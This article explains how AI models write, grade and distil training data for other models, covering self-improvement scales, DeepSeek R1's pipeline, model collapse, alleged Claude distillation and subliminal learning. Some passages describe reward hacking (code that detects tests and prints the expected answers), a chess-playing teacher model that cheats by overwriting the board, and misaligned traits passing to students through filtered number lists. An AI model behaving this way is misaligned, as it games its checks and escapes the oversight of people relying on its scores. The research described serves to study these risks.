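# AI models that train and improve other AI models: what has been demonstrated and what human oversight would require

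## How one AI model can shape another

A large language model is a program that continues text. Companies build these models in stages, and for most of the technology's history people carried out every stage. They collected the text, wrote the training software, marked the model's answers and decided what to try next. Existing models now do part of this work for new ones. They can write the exercises that a new model trains on, mark its answers, or repair the training software. Some companies expect models to eventually do all of it.

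### How a language model is made

A model consists of billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to compute a probability for every possible next token. Training changes the weights to improve these probabilities. In the first stage, the model predicts each next token in an enormous collection of text. The penalty for a prediction is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the model gave that token a probability of 0.5, the penalty is 0.69, and if it gave 0.01, the penalty is 4.6. An algorithm then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty. The model that results after trillions of predictions is called a base model.

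A base model has learned a great deal but is awkward to use. It may answer a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training turns it into a usable assistant, partly by repeating the same prediction task on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of examples, such as questions followed by good answers.

The other large part is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task several times, each attempt gets a score, and the algorithm raises the probability of the attempts that beat the average, so nobody has to supply a good answer for the model to copy. Suppose a model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right three times. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer earns zero, the average is 0.375. In a simple version of the method, each right attempt then counts as +0.625 and each wrong one as −0.375, and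 the algorithm uses these values to adjust the model's weights so that the right attempts become more likely and the wrong ones less likely.

For maths or code, a program can compute the score used in training, for instance by running a unit test (a short script that checks whether a piece of code gives the right result). Engineers call this a verifiable reward. A condolence letter can't be scored this way, so the company needs a person's or another model's judgement. In both cases, training pushes up the score, but the score may rise without the model getting better at the task, which is called reward hacking. For example, if only the tests count, code that recognises the tests and prints the expected results scores as well as code that works.

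### Where another model can step in

The simplest way for one AI model to shape another is through training data. One model, the teacher, writes text, called synthetic data, and engineers train another model, the student, on it. When the aim is for the student to reproduce the teacher's outputs, the method is called distillation. A model can also filter training data, influencing what the student learns by choosing which human-written pages to keep.

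A model can also grade another model's outputs. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses "evaluator" for anything that turns an output into a signal of quality. It reserves "verifier" for evaluators that come with a guarantee, such as a program that checks mathematical proofs, and "judge" for models that give a verdict without one. A judge costs little to run and doesn't tire, but the student learns to produce whatever the judge rates highly, even when the judge is wrong. The survey ranks formal verifiers highest and a model's unaided assessment of its own work lowest, and observes that researchers have demonstrated stronger self-improvement with higher-ranked evaluators.

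A model can also shape another by editing code, either the software that trains it or its scaffold, which is the code around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A better scaffold can make a system more capable without any training, so the model's weights stay the same. Changes to a scaffold are also easier to check than changes to weights, because people can read code line by line but can't read weights that way.

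A model with the right scaffold is an agent that acts over many steps, using tools such as a code editor and a terminal. An agent can run a whole training job. It prepares the data, starts the run, changes a setting and restarts the run if it crashes, and compares the results. A person who used to follow each step may now see only the request and the finished model.

Chen and colleagues, who rely on Anthropic's own account of the companies, describe choosing which research questions are worth pursuing as the remaining bottleneck, with current systems already far along in carrying out work that somebody else has specified. AI companies also do plenty of work that fits none of these headings. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* lists theorists, coders, systems engineers, safety teams and people who look for new sources of data, and predicts that automation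 will reach them unevenly. Coders may soon stop typing code altogether, but it could take much longer before an AI can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

### One-off help and recursive self-improvement

*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as an AI system making a better AI system, which then makes a better one, and so on. The word "recursive" comes from computing. Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science, explained it using a family tree in the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026). To list your ancestors, you ask who your parents are, then who their parents are, and keep going.

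*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines than itself, and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who defined it more narrowly in the 2000s. Under Yudkowsky's definition, a system must get better at improving, not just at its tasks.

Companies define the term differently, which causes much confusion. According to Mint's *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some apply it to any use of AI feedback to improve models, and others only to AI that does the work fully autonomously. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the stricter definition (a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor") and adds that the company has not reached that point. Under the looser definition, this has been happening for years. John Thickstun, a computer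 scientist at Cornell, told Mint that people routinely use one generation of models to write code for the systems that produce the next.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines recursive self-improvement as a process in which the improvements from one cycle add to the capacity for further improvement. Neither a rising share of AI labour nor a better component shows this by itself. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (2026) breaks the process into steps that an outsider could check: the AI system takes part in modifying itself, it retains the modification, and the revised system does the next round of work. If the process stops before the last step, the AI's help is one-off, however impressive it is.

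In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the "self" in "self-improvement" means only that the output of the process feeds back into the process. The word can mislead people a little because it suggests one program rewriting its own code, when the loop could equally run through a laboratory full of agents, human researchers, automatic graders and computers.

### Degrees of self-improvement

Self-improvement ranges from a model that proofreads its own draft to one that builds its successor, and Chen and colleagues sort the cases along two axes. The first is what the system improves: its behaviour while in use, its weights through training, its evaluator, or the research process itself. The second is who validates the improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the validation signal is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and decide what goes into use.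 In a closed loop, the system generates, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

The authors' most important distinction across this grid is between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed evaluator outside it, so the process tends to settle and others can measure it. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria or methods of improvement, so no fixed outside standard remains. Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall on the bounded side, with a human on the loop. This count reflects published research more than industrial practice, which the authors admit they can see only through what the laboratories choose to publish. They also acknowledge that the most advanced work is the most likely to be missing.

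A second scale, from China, has five levels, and at each one the AI takes over another kind of decision. It comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a paper that 35 researchers, some of them from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, posted in September 2026. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the paper had not been peer reviewed. The levels below follow The Rundown AI's *Chinese researchers outline AI that can build its successors* (2026), and the illustrations are invented.

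| Level | What the AI takes over | Illustration: a model that writes spreadsheet formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carrying out upgrades that people designed | It writes 1,000 practice formulas to an engineer's recipe |
| 2 | Diagnosing its weak spots and deciding how to fix them | It finds that it fails on percentages and picks a remedy |
| 3 | Deciding what it learns next | It seeks out kinds of spreadsheet it has never met |
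| 4 | Deciding how it adapts once in use | It adjusts to each new customer's files |
| 5 | Redesigning the improvement process | It replaces the recipe by which it diagnoses and trains |

According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an improvement must also last beyond the task and pass to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one reply does not qualify.

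The Chinese authors placed 491 existing papers on their scale, with 75.4% at Levels 1 and 2 and 5.9%, or about 29 papers, at Level 5. Chen and colleagues appear to have found less self-improvement, but the two counts measure different things. The levels record which decisions the AI makes, and an AI can redesign its own training recipe in a small experiment while people watch the results and can stop it at any time. The Rundown AI reports that even at Level 5 the scale allows people to set objectives, protect the tests, grant computing power and veto releases. Level 5 also does not mean that the system is powerful or that the gains continue. According to the same report, sustained improvement over successive generations of models is still an open problem.

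Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, doubts that any such scale leads anywhere. He told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating ever better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He pointed out that systems that refine themselves in response to feedback have existed for decades, and said the hard part is to do the research behind a stronger successor, improve the hardware too and test everything exhaustively in the real world. His objection is stronger against a loop with no people in it than against partial automation, where people still supply the hardware and the testing. In the same article, Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, made what seems a more practical observation, that the paper describes a gradual handover of responsibility and there may never be an obvious last model that humans built.

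### Five questions to ask of every case

If the handover is gradual, a single label will leave out most of it, because a system can be fully automatic in one respect and depend on people in another. Five questions distinguish these respects.

1. Who sets the goal? A person can name a precise target, or give a broad aim and leave the agent to work out what needs attention. Der Spiegel (2026) reports the view of an expert named Yang that people still choose which part of the code the AI should improve, and that this is one of two reasons why today's systems fall short of genuine self-improvement. The grid of Chen and colleagues leaves this out, as they say themselves, because both of its axes take the objective as given.

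2. Who makes the data or the change? It may be a person, a stronger teacher, or the same model that will later train on the result. Headline figures about how much of a company's code AI writes answer this question and none of the others.

3. Who grades it? The choices are a program, a person or a model. Yang's other reason belongs to this question: AI is not yet good enough at evaluating its own results. Asking a judge model many times over does not repair that. Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, shows that repetition makes a check more reliable only if the runs are independent and there is already separate reason to think that the check tracks correctness.

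4. Who decides to keep it? A grade is only a number until someone acts on it. A person may approve every change, or approve only the final release, or set a rule that accepts any rise in the score. Lu treats this step as a problem of its own, since a better test score for a proposed successor does not establish that the successor will do better in real use.

5. Does the improved model run the next round? If it does not, the help was one-off. If it does, the case has the shape of a loop, and it remains to measure whether each round really adds to the next.

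In an invented example, a firm sells a small model that turns plain-English questions into database queries, and customers complain that it gets dates wrong. An engineer asks a larger model to write 5,000 practice questions about dates, each with a correct query, and trains the small model on them. A program then runs the small model's queries for 400 test questions and compares the results with answers written by staff. The score rises from 71% to 83%. The engineer reads 50 of the remaining errors, finds nothing alarming and releases the new version.

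A person set the goal, the larger model made the data, a program graded the result against answers that people wrote, and a person decided to keep it. The improved model takes no part in any further round because it is deployed to customers. Although AI did most of the work, this is still one-off help, which is Level 1 on the Chinese scale.

Now suppose that the improved small model writes the next 5,000 questions, and the score rises to 86%. The answer to the fifth question is now yes. But the extra three points do not yet show that one round of improvement helps produce the next, since another 5,000 questions from almost any competent source might have raised the score as much. To find out, the firm would have to train two copies of the model, one on questions from the improved version and one on the same number of questions from the version before it. Round one has made the model better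 at producing round two only if the first copy performs better than the second.

The firm might next drop the engineer's review and release any version with a higher score. Nobody reads the errors any more, and the loop is closed in the sense that Chen and colleagues use. The score still depends on human judgment, because people wrote the answers to the 400 test questions. If the firm also lets the model write new test questions and answers, the score can climb to 100% while customers still get the wrong dates.

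## Models that write or grade another model's training data

Developers began using models to write and grade training data in late 2022. Before that, they mostly paid people to write example answers and to pick the better of two answers, which is slow and expensive.

*Self-Instruct* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, December 2022) started from 175 tasks that people had written. The researchers showed eight tasks at a time to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and had it write new ones with answers. A simple filter removed tasks that overlapped too much with earlier ones, leaving about 52,000 instructions. Training GPT-3 on them raised its score on a set of unfamiliar tasks by 33 percentage points.

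*Self-Instruct* used the same model as teacher and student, but Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) used two. A stronger OpenAI model wrote 52,000 examples for less than $500, and the team trained the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA on them for less than $100. Five of the researchers then compared the two models' answers blind, and preferred the student 90 times and the teacher 89 times. This result made copying look easier than it is, because human raters overestimate such students. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) found that they pick up a teacher's confident style much faster than its knowledge.

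Constitutional AI, which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic described in December 2022, also had a model do the grading. People write a list of principles, called the constitution. In the first stage, the model answers a provocative request, criticises its answer using a randomly chosen principle, and rewrites the answer. The researchers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model writes two answers to each request, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. The researchers use these choices to train a preference model, whose score becomes the reward in reinforcement learning. People still judged which answers were helpful, but nobody labelled answers as harmful or harmless. Models also wrote about three-quarters of the roughly 183,000 provocative requests.

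### The distillation objective

Distillation takes two forms, and the choice depends on how much of the teacher the developers can see. If they have its weights, they can compute the probability that it gives to every possible next token, and train the student to match the whole list. Let T(v) be the teacher's probability for token v at some point in a text, and S(v) the student's. The penalty at that point is

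Σ T(v) · log( T(v) / S(v) ),

where the sum runs over all tokens v. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero only when the two lists agree. Training adds it up over every position in the text and adjusts the student's weights to reduce it.

Developers who have only the teacher's text use the ordinary penalty for next-token prediction,

−log S(y),

where y is the token that the teacher wrote.

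Suppose a sentence begins "The meeting is on", and the teacher gives 0.7 to "Monday", 0.2 to "Tuesday" and 0.1 to "Friday", while the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The first formula gives a penalty of 0.085. Under the second, the student sees only one of the three words. The penalty is 0.69 if the teacher wrote "Monday", 1.20 for "Tuesday" and 1.61 for "Friday", which averages 0.887 over many samples. This average is 0.802 higher than the first penalty, but the difference is the entropy of the teacher's probabilities, so no change to the student can reduce it. With unlimited text, both formulas therefore push the student towards the same probabilities. With limited text, the whole list gives the student far more information than one word drawn from it.

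Developers often filter the teacher's text before training the student on it. If a teacher solves 40% of its problems and a program discards the wrong solutions, the student trains only on correct ones. The student can then become more reliable than its teacher, because the filter has added information that the teacher lacked.

### How DeepSeek built R1 and its students

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, along with six smaller models trained on R1's output. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes the training pipeline in unusual detail. The pipeline starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights and had been trained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

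The first model, R1-Zero, was trained without a teacher model. The team gave the base model questions in maths, code, science and logic, had it attempt each one 16 times, and ran reinforcement learning for 10,400 steps. Programs computed the reward, which had one part for a correct answer and one for the right format. The algorithm subtracted the average reward for the 16 attempts from each attempt's reward, then divided the result by the standard deviation of those rewards. The model's score on the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The team did not use a model as a grader at this stage because, in its experience, models learn to exploit such graders during large-scale reinforcement learning.

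R1-Zero's output, however, was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese. To fix this, the team collected thousands of questions, sampled several solutions to each from R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and legible. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural conversational style. A language model then rewrote more, using their rewrites as examples, and people checked the results. Training the base model on this small set produced a first intermediate model that followed instructions much better but was worse at maths. Its AIME score fell to 59.0%, and a round of reinforcement learning brought it back up to 74.0%.

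The team then had the improved model answer a large set of questions several times each, and kept only the correct answers as training data. When no program could check an answer, DeepSeek-V3, the company's existing assistant model, judged whether it was correct by comparing it with a reference answer. This produced about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 or so covered writing, factual questions, translation and similar tasks. The team took many of these from V3's own training data, and for some tasks had V3 write out its reasoning before the answer. The full set has 804,745 examples, including 395,285 in maths and 211,129 in code. The examples average 5,355 tokens.

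The team started again from the base model, trained it on this set, and then ran 1,700 more steps of reinforcement learning to produce R1. In this stage, models supplied the reward for open-ended requests. To train the model that scores helpfulness, the team had V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, with the order shuffled, and kept 66,000 pairs that had a clear winner. They used this reward only in the last 400 steps because training on it for longer led to reward hacking.

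The last stage added less than two points on the AIME, for a final score of 79.8%. The largest gains came on two benchmarks where a model grades responses to open-ended requests. The score rose from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard. Some of this may not be real improvement, because V3 had used ArenaHard's prompt format to judge the 66,000 pairs. R1 was therefore trained on one AI judge's preferences and then graded by another with similar instructions.

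Models also helped to build some of the automatic checks. For 7,655 programming-contest problems whose official tests are not public, an older DeepSeek model wrote programs that generate test cases. The team removed tests that correct human solutions failed and selected tests that caught faulty ones. A verifiable reward can therefore depend on an AI system's work too, although here the team checked that work against people's past solutions.

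DeepSeek then trained six open models from other companies on the same roughly 800,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. The number in each model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Student | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5% |
| Llama 8B | 50.4% |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7% |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6% |
| Llama 70B | 70.0% |

The 2024 AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap between the last two students is smaller than one problem. It is much clearer that a model with 32 billion weights got within about seven points of a teacher roughly twenty times its size after training only to predict the next token of its teachers' text.

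The team also tested whether the small model could do as well without a teacher. They ran reinforcement learning directly on the 32-billion-weight Qwen base model for more than 10,000 steps, and it reached 47.0%, against 72.6% for the distilled copy. This is probably because reinforcement learning can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes finds by itself, and a small model rarely finds the good ones, whereas training on a teacher's text provides them directly.

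This comparison leaves out the resources needed to make the teacher, and it covers only one recipe for reinforcement learning. In March 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team reported 79.5% for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size trained mainly with reinforcement learning, although that run did not start from a bare base model. So small models can score well through trial and error. However, a later experiment by the same team suggests that learning from a teacher takes less compute. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), a model with 8 billion weights improved from 55.0% to 67.6% on the AIME after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning. From the same starting point, it reached 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, in which the student wrote the text and the teacher supplied its own probabilities for every token.

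In DeepSeek's loop, people set the goals, supplied the style of reasoning, checked part of the data and decided when each stage was finished. Models wrote nearly all the reasoning text and graded part of it. Each intermediate model helped make the next, but engineers had planned each handover, and the pipeline ended with R1 and the student models trained on its output.

### What other developers disclose

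Several developers described similar methods in 2025. Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* states that the company trained all its Gemma 3 models by distillation, using the first of the two formulas. To save storage, it sampled 256 tokens from the teacher's list at each position and ignored the rest. Meta announced that it had used a much larger model, Llama 4 Behemoth, as the teacher for the Llama 4 models it released. Moonshot AI, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, used a model to rephrase reference texts before training Kimi K2 on them. In its test, a model trained with one pass through ten different rephrasings scored 28.9% on a set of factual questions, compared with 23.8% after ten passes through the original text.

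Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025) lists "data we generated internally" among the training sources, but doesn't give the amount or name the model that produced it. Frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat research, confirmed that the company has itself seen improvements from this. All three accounts come from Anthropic, and none would let an outsider identify every model that wrote, filtered or graded a model's training data.

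Even a developer that avoids synthetic data may train on some. Guo and colleagues used only web pages and e-books for DeepSeek-V3-Base, but noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. They write that they did not include such text on purpose, and that the base model may have learned from those models indirectly. Peer review for *Nature*, which published a revised version of the paper, led the team to clarify what kinds of data it had used, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

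### Model collapse

If models fill the web with text and later models learn from that text, errors could build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov and colleagues tested this on a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next generation on that, and repeated the process. The text got steadily worse, and by the ninth generation the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits in different colours. They call this decline model collapse. Rare things disappear from the output first, and later the output narrows until it bears little resemblance to the original data.

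A normal distribution shows why. Suppose the heights in a population average 170 cm with a standard deviation of 10 cm, so the variance is 100. We measure 100 people at random and use the average and variance of their heights to define a normal distribution, which is the new model. We then draw 100 heights from this model, fit another model to them, and repeat.

A sample varies slightly less around its own average than around the true one. With 100 draws, each round of fitting therefore reduces the variance by 1% on average. After 100 rounds, the expected variance is 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37 of the original, or about 37 cm², which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 6 cm. In the original population, one person in 741 is taller than 2 metres. With the average still at 170 cm and a standard deviation of 6 cm, about one in three million would be.

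Each fit also moves the average at random, and after 100 rounds it is typically about 8 cm from where it began. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 would correct the 1% bias, but the random errors would still accumulate, and in most runs the variance would eventually shrink towards zero.

The standard reply is that nobody trains models like this, because developers keep the real data. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor damage when each generation kept a random 10% of the original text. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared replacing the data in every round with adding the new data to the old. They proved that, for a simple linear model, the test error grows without limit if the data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its starting value if the new data is added to the old.

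The same thing happens in the heights example. If each round adds 100 new draws to the pile and refits to the whole pile, the variance is expected to fall by 1% in the first round, 1/4 of 1% in the second, 1/9 of 1% in the third, and so on. The expected variance never falls below about 98.4% of the original, even though only 1% of the pile is real by round 100.

But the pile in this example grows to 10,000 heights. If a developer can train on only 100 per round, and ten of those come from newly measured people, the expected variance settles at about 95%. If the same ten people are used every round, it settles at about 86%. So real data prevents collapse, but when the number of heights per round is fixed, the variance that remains depends on how much of the data is real and whether the real data is new. New real data is also getting harder to identify, as the OpenAI answers in DeepSeek's web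 pages illustrate.

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter meaning of collapse, under which a model collapses if it stops improving as its dataset grows. In the paper's analysis of regression models, a fixed share of flawed synthetic data, even 1%, can cause this. The model doesn't degenerate, but its performance levels off at a point where clean data would have let it keep improving.

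Checking outputs is the other safeguard, and DeepSeek relied on it heavily. It works well against errors, because the next model doesn't train on wrong solutions that a program has discarded, but it does much less to preserve variety. If a teacher solves a hard problem on 5% of its attempts and the developer samples eight attempts, there is a 66% chance that all of them fail and the problem drops out of the training data. An easy problem almost always stays in. A filter for correctness can therefore speed up the loss of rare material unless the developer samples more on hard problems. Some outputs also can't be checked reliably, and DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its reinforcement learning because it had no good way to establish whether they were right.

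Given how developers work, runaway collapse looks avoidable, and models such as R1 are good evidence that several rounds of checked synthetic data can improve a model. There is much less evidence for writing, advice and other work that only people or other models can judge, and for long chains of models in which each generation's real data already contains text written by the previous one.

### Distillation without permission

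Customers who buy access to a model can use its output to train other models. Most providers' terms forbid using the output to build a competing model, but this is hard to enforce because a request for training data can look just like any other request.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its reply) and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. When Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was distilling Claude, MiniMax allegedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. DeepSeek's exchanges included tasks in which Claude graded answers against a scoring guide. If the accusation is right, Claude served as a reward model for a competitor's reinforcement learning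 as well as a source of text.

In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April, according to Constantin's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), names seven developers and gives counts for five.

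| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | What Anthropic alleges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million | Made Claude write out its reasoning, to train Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million | Passed customers' requests to Claude and saved replies |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million | Did the same with selected users of coding tools |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million | Had Claude clean, score and filter training data |
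| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 | Replayed its own users' sessions through Claude |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't be used to rank the companies. The number of exchanges also isn't the number of training examples, because a single coding task can take hundreds of exchanges and a developer may discard most of what it collects. Still, the quantities are large compared with the 804,745 examples used to train R1's student models.

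The main target was Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides from customers because it is good training material. Claude returns a coded reference to its reasoning so that a conversation can continue without revealing the text. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. The company now has Claude summarise its reasoning, among other countermeasures. It also warns that a student model does not inherit the safeguards that stop Claude from helping with weapons or cyberattacks when it learns Claude's skills.

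Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and outsiders cannot inspect its logs. The logs are good evidence of who sent which requests, if the attribution is right, but weaker evidence of the training that followed, which took place on other companies' computers. The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much a student model gained. Anthropic says that fewer exchanges than these can bring significant gains, but it bases this on internal research for which it gives no figures.

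The NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA have also jointly alleged that six Chinese developers had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' strategy. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. But when Americans made similar claims in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3, several researchers objected that there was no evidence for them, and some pointed to the model's own technical innovations, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Those innovations don't rule out distillation, since a developer can distil another company's model and still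 do original work.

The companies have said very little. None of the three accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) appeared. After the September report, Moonshot declined to comment, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not reply to a request outside business hours, according to NDTV Profit. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American agencies' allegations groundless, described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies use too, and threatened countermeasures, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry is right that the technique is common, but that does not settle whether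 these companies used false accounts to apply it to Claude.

The allegations about data supply are the most troublesome for anyone who wants to check a model. Anthropic reports that SenseTime bought transcripts of conversations with Claude from data vendors, who got them from services that logged their users' exchanges. A buyer in that market has to trust the vendor about which model wrote the text. Reading the text may not help, because a teacher model can pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. Moonshot's alleged relay makes the problem worse. Over ten days, Claude reportedly answered almost 300,000 requests from customers who believed they were using Kimi. A developer that bought access to Kimi in that period and trained a student model on the answers could, in good faith, have wrongly recorded Kimi as the teacher.

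## Traits that pass from teacher to student through unrelated data

A student model can pick up its teacher's traits from text that has nothing to do with them. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in July 2025, and *Nature* published their study in April 2026. In their best-known example, a model instructed to love owls writes lists of numbers, and a copy of the model trained on those lists begins to name the owl as its favourite animal. Developers normally filter synthetic data before using it, so it matters how well filters can block a trait that no single line of the data shows.

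### The experiment

Most later studies follow the same procedure, which Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out in detail.

1. The researchers give a model a system prompt (a standing instruction that comes before the conversation) telling it that it loves cats and thinks about them all the time. This model is the teacher. They can also train the trait into its weights.
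2. They ask the teacher for something unrelated, such as a piece of code or, more often, the continuation of a list of numbers. In an example from Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, the list is 192, 437, 362, 144, 711, and the teacher adds 654, 823, 571, 298, 436.
3. A program throws away every reply that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
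4. The researchers train the student on about 10,000 of the remaining lists. The student starts out as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about cats.
5. They ask the student for its favourite animal in 50 different wordings, 100 times each, and count the answers that name the cat.

Nief and colleagues ran this experiment with several animals on Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-7B. Before training, the model named the wolf in 8.9% of its answers. After training on a wolf-loving teacher's number lists, it named the wolf in up to 50.4% when the researchers used Qwen's usual system prompt for both training and testing. Feng and colleagues reached 87% with cats and 25,800 lists. Some students also mention their animal in short stories or everyday advice, even when they avoid answering the direct question.

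Cloud and colleagues also used a misaligned teacher, one inclined to give harmful answers. According to a Japanese summary of the study, Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), the teacher's students gave harmful answers too, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports how often students pick up a related habit, cheating at chess. Three of the four researchers had worked on the original study, so this is an extension more than an independent check. The teacher cheats when it plays a chess program it can't beat fairly, for example by overwriting the position on the board. Students trained on 100,000 of the teacher's number lists tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the untrained model. Control students, whose teachers lacked the habit, tried it in at most 7.3% of games, so training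 on numbers does not by itself cause the cheating.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues found that shuffling the numbers within each reply destroys the signal, so it can't lie only in which numbers the teacher prefers. They also found that the preference for owls passes between models that share a base model but not, for instance, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. The numbers therefore seem to carry something that only a model closely related to the teacher can use, rather than a coded message about owls, which any capable student should be able to learn.

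### Why shared starting weights matter

The effect occurs even in a tiny image classifier. In Feng and colleagues' version, the network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three extra outputs. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits, with no training on its extra outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and trains only to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It learns to classify digits without ever seeing a digit or a label. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) explains that all 13 outputs draw on the same hidden layers, so the teacher's digit training also changes the three extra outputs.

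Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this when the changes are small. Let θ₀ be the shared starting weights, and let f be the list of everything the model outputs on the unrelated prompts. Training on the trait moves the teacher by a small step d, to θ₀ + d. Let J be the matrix that gives the change in each output per unit of change in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by roughly

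f(θ₀ + d) − f(θ₀) ≈ Jd.

The student begins at θ₀ and takes one gradient step to reduce half the squared distance between its outputs and the teacher's. If η is the size of the step, the student moves by

s = η JᵀJd.

The inner product of two steps is positive if they point less than 90° apart and negative if they point more than 90° apart. Here it is

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η |Jd|²,

which is a squared length times a positive number, so it is never negative. Whatever the prompts were about, the student doesn't move against the direction that the teacher took. If the teacher got to θ₀ + d by a gradient step that raised its score on some trait, the student's score on that trait also rises or, at worst, stays the same. The result survives if the student trains on token probabilities, because the squared length then becomes a variance, which can't be negative either.

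Suppose a model has just two weights, a and b, which both start at zero. Its output on the unrelated task is 3a + b, and its score for the trait is a + 2b. Training on the trait moves the teacher to a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, which raises both its trait score and its unrelated output to 0.5. The student starts from the same zero weights and trains only on the teacher's unrelated output. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, one step takes it to a = 0.15 and b = 0.05. Its unrelated output now matches the teacher's exactly, and its trait score has risen to 0.25, half the teacher's.

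A student built differently might have 3a − 2b as its unrelated output. It can match the same 0.5 by moving to a = 0.115 and b = −0.077, but its trait score falls to about −0.04. The theorem's guarantee depends on the student having the same J as the teacher.

The theorem gives no minimum size for the effect, which is zero if the teacher's change doesn't affect the unrelated outputs at all. The student's step could also be 89.9° away from the teacher's and still satisfy the theorem, and in a model with billions of weights the resulting effect could be far too small to notice.

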